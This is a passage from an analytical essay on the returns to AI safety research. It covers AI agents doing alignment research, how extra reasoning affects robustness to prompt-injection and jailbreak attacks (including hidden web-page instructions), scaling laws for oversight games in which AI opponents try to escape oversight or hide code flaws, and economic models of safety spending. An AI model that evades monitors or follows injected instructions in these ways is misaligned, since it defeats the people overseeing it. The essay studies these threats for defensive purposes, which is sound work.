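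Giving the agents human ideas as starting points did not help. On jailbreaks, teams that began with five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods they were no more diverse than the others. In the April trial, by contrast, different starting directions made a large difference. The two studies used different problems, and people had written detailed proposals for one and vague suggestions for the other, so it is unclear how much diversity a team can preserve by planning for it. In another test, the score was 23.3 percent with the shared forum and 17.1 percent without it, but the researchers ran each version only once and said that scores varied by more than that between repeated runs.

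The researchers also tried agents on a model close to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and raised its score on the ten faults to 65 percent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This result is more relevant to a laboratory than results on small models. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the agent was optimising for scores on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to compare the two versions.

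### Research questions without a score

Much safety research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions from papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

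The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the conclusions unsupported, though each paper had minor findings that interested them. The agents tended to start with an ambitious hypothesis, test it on a small dataset and abandon it too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five.

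Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably have made no difference. They initially had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth when the agents' own automated reviews still recommended rejection. One agent used the extra day for a new experiment that failed, and the other submitted a final draft that its automated reviewer again rejected. The marginal return on the sixth day was therefore close to zero.

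These results come from two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the original experiments, also improved all ten scores in the August study, where it had a number to increase and used extra hours to make progress. Without such a number, it had trouble judging which results mattered and when to start again.

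The failures were at least visible. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find an alignment solution, which a laboratory would know about, and believing in a solution that contains an undetected error. The agents' automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether those reviewers recognised good research or rejected everything.

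### Spending compute on the safety method

A laboratory can also spend compute on running a safety method rather than on research to improve it. *The Sweet Lesson* argues for safety methods that benefit from extra compute. Its title refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods able to use more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. If AI capabilities benefit from compute and safety methods don't, safety methods are likely to fall behind.

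For such a method to work, its result has to be safe in the limit of unlimited compute, and a realistic amount of compute has to get close enough to that limit. The essay proposes that theorists study the limit and experimenters check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice. One commenter points out that a method can improve and then get worse. Developers often train a language model to score well with a second model that imitates human ratings. If they train for too long, the imitated rating keeps rising while the real quality falls, though less so when the second model is larger.

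The clearest measurements concern inference compute, which a trained model uses to reason before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The experiments varied how much the model reasoned and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of attempts. In one test, the model solved an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it answered a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions.

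The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. In some cases it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs to reason a little before it can follow the attacker's instructions. The benefit was clearest when the rules were unambiguous. On requests for harmful information, attackers could often find wording that made it debatable whether an answer broke the rules, and their success rate did not always fall with more reasoning.

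Diminishing returns are a greater problem when there is an attacker who can also spend more. Suppose a single attempt has a small chance of success that is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's compute. An attacker who doubles the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds, and the defender needs four times as much compute to cancel this out. If the chance were instead inversely proportional to the square of compute, the defender would need only 41 percent more.

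Later work found that the slope can be negative. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning can protect smaller open models. But longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when an attacker could read the intermediate steps. This might happen because each step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is 1 percent per step, it rises to 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred.

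The return on inference compute also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. It proposes that reasoning helps most when an attack resembles something in the model's training data, so even brief training on examples of attacks could raise the return on later reasoning. If so, this training and inference compute are complements, and a laboratory that increased only inference compute might see a flat curve when increasing both could have produced a steep one.

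These inference-compute curves describe a running cost. Letting a model reason for twice as long makes every answer more expensive, whereas a laboratory pays for a research result once and can apply it to many models. Even a precise exponent for inference compute would therefore not measure the returns to safety research.

### Oversight when both sides improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a different kind of scaling, in which the models themselves become more capable. They had AI models play games between an overseer and an opponent trying to escape oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player wins:

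chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then compared the ratings with a measure of each model's general ability. They modeled skill at a game as flat until general ability reaches a minimum level, then rising in a straight line until the player has mastered the game, then flat again. A simple counting game showed all three stages. In the four oversight games, the slopes differed greatly between the two roles.

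| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a laboratory | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

If both players' general ability rises by 400 points, the overseer's odds of winning are multiplied by 10^(m − n), where m is the overseer's slope and n is the opponent's. An even chance of winning rises to 76 percent if the overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 1/2, and falls to 24 percent if the slopes are reversed. In the code game, stronger opponents did better mostly because more of their flaws worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker opponents, so the opponent's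 steep slope may flatten once nearly all the flaws work.

The last column gives the chance that every step of nested oversight succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The escape game has the lowest figure, even though its slopes favour the overseer, because the starting positions also matter.

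Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the process more chances to fail. Suppose that both slopes are 1, that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that the total gap in general ability is 800 points. The process then has a 9 percent chance of success with one step, 25 percent with two, 33 percent with four and 27 percent with eight. A laboratory that tried only one and two steps would see its chance of success almost triple, and might not expect further steps to start lowering it so soon.

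Engels and colleagues scale general ability, so a response curve for compute needs one more assumption. If each tenfold increase in the overseer's compute adds k points to its general rating, and the opponent stays the same, then

overseer's odds of winning are proportional to compute^(m × k/400)

With m = 1 and k = 100, the exponent is 1/4, and the chance of success has diminishing returns from the start. Returns could increase at some point only if ten times the compute multiplied the overseer's odds by more than ten. The value of k is only an example. The overseer's gain may also be smaller in practice, since a laboratory that can build a stronger overseer can probably also build a stronger system that needs oversight.

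### From test scores to catastrophe

These experiments used tasks that a computer or a judge could score easily. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and its *When AI builds itself* notes that people chose both the problem and the way of scoring it. In the August study, the researchers excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored above 90 percent or below 5 percent. This was sensible because they needed room to detect progress, but it means they measured returns where progress was likely to be visible, and did not measure them for faults that no benchmark covers.

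More dangerous faults may take longer to study. If a model misbehaves only after days of independent work, testing for that fault also takes days. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days when each method needs half an hour of training and a short test. If each method needed a three-day test and each agent could run only one test at a time, the same search would take 90 days. Even if the response curve had the same shape when measured in methods tried, each method would take far longer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* raises slower testing as a reason alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

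None of the experiments measures how its scores relate to the risk of catastrophe, and that relationship could completely change the shape of the curve. Suppose that a safety score grows as the budget to the power a, and that hazard falls as the score to the power c, so that hazard falls as the budget to the power a × c. At a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, each addition to the budget raises the chance of survival by more than the last only if a × c is above about 2.6. For the smaller model in the week-long runs, a was 0.15, so c would have to be above 17, which means that a 10 percent higher score would have to cut the hazard by about 80 percent. For the larger model, a was 0.6, so c would have to be above about 4, and the same improvement would have to cut the hazard by about a third. Nobody has measured c, and it may be close to zero for faults that have little to do with losing control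 of AI.

Experiments inside companies could use real safety work instead of benchmarks. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on whether AI tools raise productivity as much on safety teams as on other teams. They recommend that companies track the difference, and suggest randomised trials in which some researchers work with AI and others without it. They think it is easiest to start with tests of AI systems on research tasks and surveys of company staff, because randomised trials take a lot of effort.

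## Estimating the curve from expert judgment

No experiment has yet measured how safety research affects the probability of catastrophe, so estimates of that part of the response curve have to rely on expert judgment. But experts rarely give a whole curve. They might say that the risk is 75 percent if the world does one thing and 40 percent if it does another, and an analyst then has to fit a function to those two numbers. The analyst's choice of function can affect the result more than the experts' estimates do.

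### From two probabilities to a rate of learning

Gan's model is useful here because it makes every step explicit. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, from which Gan takes the 75 and 40 percent risks, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The higher figure applies if development runs at full speed and the lower one under a safety-case regime. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.)

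Gan's 12-month pause represents this regime and takes up the first 12 of the 18 months. Capability research and compute growth stop, while safety research continues with its usual 5 percent of compute. The question is how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that far.

In terms of cumulative hazard, that is a fall from 1.386 to 0.511. If the pause itself were perfectly safe, a year of research would have to multiply the hazard by 0.37, which takes 0.083 units of safety knowledge a month. But the models that already exist could still cause a catastrophe during the pause. On Gan's assumptions this hazard starts at 0.0024 a month, so research has to achieve slightly more:

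(0.0024/σ) × (1 − e^(−12σ)) + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause and the second is the hazard afterwards. Solving for safety productivity, σ, gives 0.086 a month.

The answer depends heavily on treating the regime as that particular pause, because Gan's equations give very different results for other pauses from the same two probabilities.

| What the 40 percent figure represents | Safety productivity per month |
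|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start (Gan's choice) | 0.086 |
| 6-month pause at the start | 0.169 |
| 24-month pause at the start | 0.045 |
| 12-month pause at the start, with the safety share raised to 20 percent | 0.057 |
| 12-month pause halfway through the rise in capability | 0.35 |

The last figure is so high because a later pause is more dangerous and less useful. By then the models are capable enough to add a lot of hazard during the pause, and a quarter of the original hazard has already passed, so new knowledge cannot reduce it. A safety-case regime might also lower the risk without any research, for instance by keeping dangerous models out of use. In that case even 0.045 could be too high. Gan acknowledges that choosing this pause makes safety research productive.

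### Where the square root comes from

Safety productivity gives the rate of learning at a 5 percent share of compute. To work out what a larger share would achieve, Gan adds a second formula, where s is the safety share and y is the rate of learning relative to the rate at 5 percent:

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

The first half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. The AI Futures Project's judgments provide no evidence for that half or for the square root, because Gan applies both probabilities to a laboratory that gives safety 5 percent of its compute, and at that share y equals 1 whatever the exponent. A straight line or a square would fit the 75 and 40 percent figures equally well, but would give very different predictions for higher shares. The table below uses Gan's equations and assumes that the extra compute comes from customers, so capability research continues at the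 same pace.

| Safety share | Risk if returns follow a square root | Risk if returns are linear | Risk if returns follow a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 65% | 51% | 19% |
| 20% | 51% | 19% | 1% |

Even if everyone agreed on the square root, the result would still depend on how much learning needs no dedicated compute. Doubling the safety share would lower the risk to 55 percent if all learning needed dedicated compute, but only to 73 percent if nine tenths of it needed none.

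One judgment at a different share would help, but it would not be enough to determine the curve's shape. If the AI Futures Project had also put the risk at 60 percent for a 10 percent share, the returns exponent could be 0.4, with all learning depending on dedicated compute and a curve that keeps flattening as the share rises. The exponent could also be 1, with about 69 percent of learning needing no dedicated compute and a curve that is a straight line.

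Gan says that matching the 40 percent figure does not validate the assumed returns to safety compute. The paper tests its rules on 13 versions of how safety research might work, some with lower productivity and others in which knowledge transfers poorly to stronger models. All 13 use the same returns to safety compute, so the test cannot show how the rules would perform if the square-root assumption were wrong.

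### Risk in a world that tries harder

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover under plans that differ in how hard the world tries to avoid one. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank, describes Plan D, at one end of the range, as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Plan A, at the other end, is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, but his more recent estimate for Plan A is about 19 percent.

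The revision makes a large difference to any curve based on these numbers. Going from 45 to 7 percent halves the hazard three times, while going from 45 to 19 percent halves it only one and a half times. According to the essay, the 7 percent figure requires a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

Plotting risk against effort also requires a number for effort, and it isn't obvious how to compare ten people per company with an international agreement. If we assume that Plan A takes 100 times as much effort as Plan D, the two risk estimates (using the revised one for Plan A) fit at least four curves, which give different risks for a plan with ten times the effort of Plan D.

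| Shape of the curve | Risk at 10 times the effort |
|---|---|
| Hazard falls as a power of effort | 30% |
| Each doubling of effort removes the same number of percentage points | 32% |
| Each unit of effort removes the same number of percentage points | 43% |
| Effort achieves nothing below a threshold of more than 10 | 45% |

An estimate of about 30 percent for such a plan would count against the last two curves. It would not help much in choosing between the first two, since few people can judge a probability finely enough to distinguish 30 percent from 32.

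Even if we were sure that hazard falls as a power of effort, we could learn little about the exponent from these estimates. The exponent is 0.23 if Plan A takes 100 times the effort of Plan D and 0.45 if it takes ten times as much. With the original 7 percent estimate, it is 0.46 and 0.92 respectively. If safety means the chance of survival, returns diminish from the start in every case, because returns on a power-law curve can increase only when the risk is above 63 percent.

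Effort could also be measured in time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario for Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If Plan A helped only by giving researchers ten more years, the fall in risk from 45 to 19 percent would imply a safety productivity of about 0.009 a month, a tenth of Gan's figure. At Gan's rate, ten extra years would divide the hazard by about 30,000 and leave almost no risk.

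Several explanations could reconcile the two. Perhaps the first year of extra research is worth much more than the tenth, or some of the risk comes from causes that research can't remove. A long slowdown could also bring new dangers, such as a secret project that breaks the agreement. Each explanation implies a different response curve, and these estimates give no reason to prefer one over another. Gan also never meant the rate to apply to a ten-year delay, since the model allows capabilities to be delayed by at most a year.

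A bigger problem is that research isn't the main difference between Plan D and Plan A. The essay attributes most of the fall in risk to political will, partly because political will buys time to apply technical safety work. The author, whose think tank tries to persuade policymakers, acknowledges an interest in this conclusion. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris saying that companies could probably avoid much of the problem by doing about 40 things that people already know about. If Shlegeris is right, much of the gap between 45 and 19 percent reflects the use of existing methods, and giving safety researchers more compute under Plan D would close only part of it.

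The risk in worlds that adopt Plan A is also an imperfect measure of the effect of adopting it. Governments might agree to a slowdown only after a frightening accident, which would suggest that alignment was harder than people had hoped. Plan A would then seem less effective than it is. Or they might agree because they were unusually competent and would have handled AI well under any plan, which would make Plan A seem more effective than it is. A funder who wants to know what extra effort would achieve needs an estimate of the plan's effect.

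### Curves in economic models

Economists who study how much to spend on AI risk also need a response curve, and they usually assume one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is the amount each person spends, and α determines how effective the spending is. To make α easier to interpret, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the world spent a year's GDP on the problem, and calls that fraction ξ.

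In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending 10 percent of GDP every year until then would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Another 10 percent would lower it to about 0.63 percent, and a third to about 0.56 percent. Each additional 10 percent reduces the risk by half as much as the one before, so returns diminish from the first dollar and no amount of spending brings the risk below 0.5 percent.

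Jones then compares the fall in risk with the consumption people give up. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so even a small reduction in the risk of death is worth a lot. In the baseline, which doesn't count the welfare of future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5 percent.

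To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which each value was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
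| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was zero, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best level was zero in only about 13 percent of simulations.

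Jones chose these wide ranges for the effectiveness of spending rather than estimating them from data. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk.

All 10 million simulations also use the same exponential shape. Suppose instead that spending a share s of GDP each year leaves a fraction 1/(1 + (s/10%)²) of the removable risk. This curve is S-shaped, and it agrees with Jones's baseline that spending 10 percent of GDP a year removes half of that risk. The first dollar achieves almost nothing on this curve, but the best level of spending is about 17 percent of GDP, close to Jones's figure. The shape matters more when the case for spending is weak. If spending could remove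 only 15 percent of the total risk, the best level would be 2.6 percent of GDP on the exponential curve and zero on the S-shaped one.

The right test of whether any spending is worthwhile also depends on the curve's shape. Jones checks whether the first dollar is worth more than it costs. That is enough on a curve with diminishing returns, because later dollars achieve less than the first. On the S-shaped curve, the first dollar would fail this test even in the baseline, where a large programme is clearly worth its cost.

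In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid the risk of extinction from transformative AI. They conclude that even an improbable catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety research and that the world is investing far too little. They also find that the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

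Willingness to pay is the value of eliminating the danger, so it can be calculated without a response curve. This makes it a poor guide to how much to spend. In Jones's baseline, people would pay about 60 percent of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable half of the risk. If spending a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of that half, their willingness to pay would be the same, but the best amount to spend would be zero. To conclude that the world should spend more on safety research, we also need some reason to think the research would work.

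### Asking better questions

Surveys that ask only how likely a catastrophe is cannot provide that reason. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A survey about returns has to ask for the risk at different levels of spending, and wording matters even more because respondents all have to imagine the same change. One could ask, for example: "Suppose that over the next two years the leading laboratories gave safety research 5, 20 or 80 times as much compute as they do now, taking it from customers without changing the dates of new models. How likely would a catastrophe be in each case, and how likely would it be if safety compute stayed at its current level?"

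There should be at least three effort levels, spaced far apart. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 40 percent with present effort, 30 percent with four times as much and 24 percent with sixteen times as much. On a power-law curve, each fourfold increase would divide the hazard by the same number, but here the first divides it by 1.43 and the second by only 1.30. A power law fits all three answers exactly if research cannot remove part of the hazard, in which case the risk can never fall below about 16 percent.

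The expert may not believe that, in which case the answers need revising, but a small revision can be enough. If the third answer is 22 percent instead of 24, an ordinary power law with an exponent of 0.26 and no lower limit fits all three. Few people can distinguish 22 from 24 percent by introspection, so it is better to ask directly whether unlimited research could remove nearly all the risk. Asking about a fourth level of spending would help check the fit, because three answers are the minimum needed to fit a power law with a lower limit.

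Asking experts for the same judgment in different units also helps. An expert might say that each doubling of effort would remove five percentage points of risk, and also that it would remove a fifth of the remaining risk. The two statements agree when the risk is 25 percent. Starting from 40 percent, four doublings would lower the risk to 20 percent under the first rule and 16 percent under the second, and eight would lower it to zero under the first and about 7 percent under the second. Showing experts these results lets them decide which rule they meant.

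The same problem arises when an analyst adapts one person's judgment to someone who is less worried. Gan also considers a case where the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent. If a pause reduces the hazard by the same proportion in both cases, it lowers the 25 percent risk to 10 percent, and safety productivity remains 0.086 a month. If it instead reduces the probability by the same proportion, the risk falls to 13 percent and safety productivity is only 0.061. An expert who says "the pause would cut the risk by nearly half" could mean either the hazard or the probability, so the interviewer should ask for the resulting probability.

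Averaging several experts' answers can produce a curve that none of them believes in. Suppose five experts each think that the risk will stay at 50 percent until effort reaches a threshold, and will then drop at once to 10 percent. They place the threshold at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the present effort. Their average estimate is 42 percent at the present level, 34 percent at twice that level, then 26, 18 and 10 percent with each further doubling. Each doubling removes eight points, as on a logarithmic curve. Someone who saw only the averages would mistake the experts' disagreement about the threshold for agreement on diminishing returns.

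## Computing the best split between safety and capabilities

Even an exact response curve for safety would not be enough to set a budget, because the same compute has other valuable uses. In the simplest version of the problem, one decision-maker divides a fixed amount of compute between safety and capabilities once. "Capabilities" here covers everything a laboratory does with compute apart from safety research, including serving customers. This version leaves out timing and rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models rivals as firms choosing between speed and safety.

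### Equal marginal values

If moving one percentage point of compute from capabilities to safety would add more value than it removes, the laboratory should move it. It should then ask the same about the next point, and stop when the last point is worth as much in one use as in the other. Let s be the safety share, V the value of safety and W the value of capabilities. The laboratory stops where

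V′(s) = W′(1 − s)

The prime denotes a marginal return. If one use has the higher marginal value at every possible split of the laboratory's compute, that use should get all of it.

A developer will follow this rule only under some conditions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who fully shares the concerns of safety advocates but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind. It would choose the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose measures that satisfy those groups, which may do little for safety. A larger "safety budget" might then reduce risk very little, and advocates may do better to press for particular measures.

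To see how the shape of the curve matters, suppose that safety and capabilities have separate benefits with the same returns exponent, a:

total value = v × s^a + w × (1 − s)^a

The marginal returns are a × v × s^(a−1) and a × w × (1 − s)^(a−1). Setting them equal gives

s / (1 − s) = (v/w)^(1/(1−a))

If capabilities have twice the value coefficient of safety, the best split is as follows.

| Returns exponent | Safety compute to capability compute | Best safety share |
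|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 to 2.4 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| 1 | All to capabilities | 0% |

The best split is fairly even when returns diminish quickly, because extra compute soon adds little to either use. If returns hardly diminish, a moderate difference in importance justifies an extreme split. Two people who agree that capabilities matter twice as much as safety could still recommend safety shares of 30 percent and 3 percent if they disagree about how quickly returns diminish. If safety mattered twice as much as capabilities instead, its share would rise with the exponent, from 67 percent under logarithmic returns to 97 percent at an exponent of 0.8.

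With an exponent above 1, the best choice is to give everything to one use, and the rule of equal marginal values gives the worst split. If the exponent is 2, for instance, putting all the compute into capabilities is worth 2 and putting it all into safety is worth 1. The marginal returns are equal when safety gets two thirds of the compute, but the total value there is 0.67, lower than at any other split. So a laboratory that suspects increasing returns should always compare the split this rule gives with the two extremes.

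Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from choosing the wrong split. At an exponent of 0.5, the best safety share is 20 percent, but any share from 10 to 33 percent loses at most about 1 percent of the total value. With linear returns, a safety share of 33 percent would lose 17 percent.

### Safety as a condition for enjoying capabilities

Adding the two values assumes that each is worth having without the other. This might suit a safety technique that other companies can use, but a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of capabilities. It makes more sense to multiply the value of capabilities by the chance of survival:

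value = (1 − s)^c × e^(−h)

Here c is the returns exponent for capabilities and h is the cumulative hazard. Redwood Research offers definitions of safety and usefulness that fit the same formula. Safety could be the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the chance that nobody else causes one, so multiplying them gives the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe. Another definition measures usefulness as the speed of progress compared with a developer who ignored the danger, so a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as a 20 percent slowdown would.

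Gan supplies some numbers to try. In the baseline scenario, the pace of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so c is 1/2, and a 5 percent safety share goes with a 75 percent risk, which is a hazard of ln 4. Suppose, more simply than in Gan's model, that hazard falls as a power of the safety share:

h = ln 4 × (s / 5%)^(−b)

Moving a little compute to safety raises the chance of survival by a fraction b × h/s for each unit of share, and lowers the value of capabilities by a fraction c/(1 − s). At the best split these are equal, so

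s / (1 − s) = b × h / c

Since h itself depends on s, the equation needs a numerical solution.

| b | Best safety share | Risk of catastrophe at that share | Value compared with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 63% | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 35% | 41% | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 31% | 20% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 22% | 7% | 3.4 times |

As the returns to safety research improve, the best share of compute to spend on it rises until the exponent b is just above 1/2, and then falls. The best share depends on b × h, where h is the remaining hazard. Going from b = 0.2 to b = 0.5 makes b 2.5 times as large and cuts h by a bit less than half, so the product rises. Going from 0.5 to 2 makes b four times as large but divides h by more than seven, so the product falls. By then safety research works so well that a smaller share removes most of the danger, and the rest of the compute does more good elsewhere.

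Jones finds the same pattern for the whole economy. As spending becomes more effective, the best level of spending rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent of GDP and then falls to 12.5 percent. So even if safety research is very productive, it doesn't follow that we should spend much more on it, and high productivity can even be a reason not to.

In this model, the best allocation gives some resources to both safety and capabilities for every value of b, even though safety, measured by the reciprocal of hazard, has increasing returns at b = 2. This is because there are no benefits without capabilities, and the formula makes catastrophe certain without safety research. The formula is unrealistic when safety's share is very small, since some learning about safety needs no dedicated compute.

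A laboratory should raise its safety share if b × h / c is greater than s / (1 − s) at its present share, and it can check this without solving for the best share. At a 5 percent share with c = 1/2, the answer depends on the present risk.

| Present risk | b must exceed | Doubling safety compute must cut hazard by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 16% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 84% |

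Someone who puts the risk at 75 percent should therefore want more safety compute even if safety research is close to useless, and someone who puts it at 1 percent should want more only if the research works extremely well. For estimates in between, the decision depends on the returns to research. The best share of compute for safety also rises with the risk. With b = 1/2, it is 35 percent if the risk at a 5 percent share is 75 percent, 14 percent if that risk is 25 percent, and about 5 percent if that risk is 5 percent.

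The returns to capabilities matter as much as the returns to safety. With b at 1/2 and the initial risk at 75 percent, the best safety share is 24 percent if capabilities have linear returns, 35 percent if c is 1/2, and 52 percent if c is 0.2. The share rises because the laboratory loses little by moving some compute to safety when capability returns diminish steeply.

Redwood Research also concludes from diminishing returns to capability that making a developer more powerful leads it to spend more on safety. The formula gives the same result if hazard depends on the amount of safety compute rather than its share of the total. A laboratory with twice as much compute would use 68 percent more for safety, although the share would fall from 35 to 29 percent. Redwood Research expects the real effect to be weaker because capability advances spread to other companies. The calculation also assumes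 that extra capability compute doesn't increase hazard. If hazard grew with the square root of capability compute, the best safety share for the original laboratory would be 39 percent instead of 35, because taking compute from capabilities would reduce hazard directly.

### The smallest worthwhile budget

If returns to safety effort follow an S-shaped curve, a safety programme may be worthwhile only if it is large enough. Suppose the returns follow the curve used earlier, 17E²/(E² + 16), where E is effort, and each unit of effort takes a fixed amount of value away from other uses. A fixed amount is a fair approximation while safety uses only a small part of the compute.

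To find the smallest budget worth choosing, draw the curve, put a ruler through the origin, and lower it from the vertical until it touches the curve. The slope of a line from the origin to a point on the curve is the average return there, so the ruler touches at the highest average return. Marginal and average returns are equal at that point. For this curve the average return is

17E / (E² + 16)

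Safety gained per unit of effort is highest at 4 units of effort, where it is 2.125. If a unit of effort is worth more than 2.125 units of safety, no budget produces enough safety to justify the effort. If it is worth less, the best budget is above 4 units. The best budget is about 4.2 units when a unit of effort is worth 2 units of safety, and about 6.6 when it is worth 1. A budget of 1, 2 or 3 units is never best, whatever effort is worth. *Maximizing the Ratio of a Generalized Sigmoid to its Argument*, which is about choosing the power of a radio transmitter with limited energy, proves that every smooth S-shaped curve has exactly one point where this ratio is highest.

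Marginal returns on this curve begin to fall at 2.3 units, well before the point where the ruler touches it. A funder who stopped at 2.3 units would stop too early, because later units would not yet have made up for the low returns on the early ones.

A funder can use the same point to decide how many research agendas to support. Suppose many agendas each have this curve and their benefits add up. With 4 units to spend, putting everything into one agenda yields 8.5 units of safety, and splitting the money between two yields 6.8. With 8 units, one agenda yields 13.6 and two yield 17. The table gives the results for a funder with 20 units.

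| Agendas funded | Effort on each | Total safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 34.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20.0 |

A funder with less than 4 units should concentrate on one agenda, and a funder with much more should add agendas while keeping each near 4 units. For this curve, funding two agendas equally is better than funding one when the total passes about 5.7 units. Small funders can also gain by pooling their money. Two funders with 2 units each produce 6.8 units of safety if they back different agendas, and 8.5 if they back the same one.

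In *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, Udell and Boyd (2014) study the general problem, in which every agenda can have a different S-shaped curve. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They replace the early part of each curve with a straight line from the curve's starting point to the point where the line is tangent to the curve. The resulting problem has no increasing returns and is easy to solve. They then correct the answer where the lines and curves differ. In an example with 36 auctions, the best plan gave nearly every item either the minimum bid or a bid beyond the region of increasing returns.

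The correction is small for a funder with a single budget. The easy solution loses at most the largest gap between any one curve and its straight line. For the curve above, that is about 1.1 units of safety, whether there are ten agendas or a thousand. A funder with a large portfolio can therefore almost ignore increasing returns within agendas, as long as it gives none of them a token grant.

All this assumes that the agendas' benefits add together. If the agendas are parts of one defence that must all work, giving some no resources could make the rest worthless.

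### Choosing without knowing the shape

A laboratory usually has to choose a budget before it knows which curve it faces. Suppose spending a share s of compute on safety has a downside equivalent to 100 × s percentage points of catastrophe risk, so a 10 percent share has a downside of 10 points. On curve A, this spending averts 40 × √(s/0.4) points of risk. On curve B, it averts nothing below a threshold share and 40 points at or above it. The table gives the points averted minus the downside.

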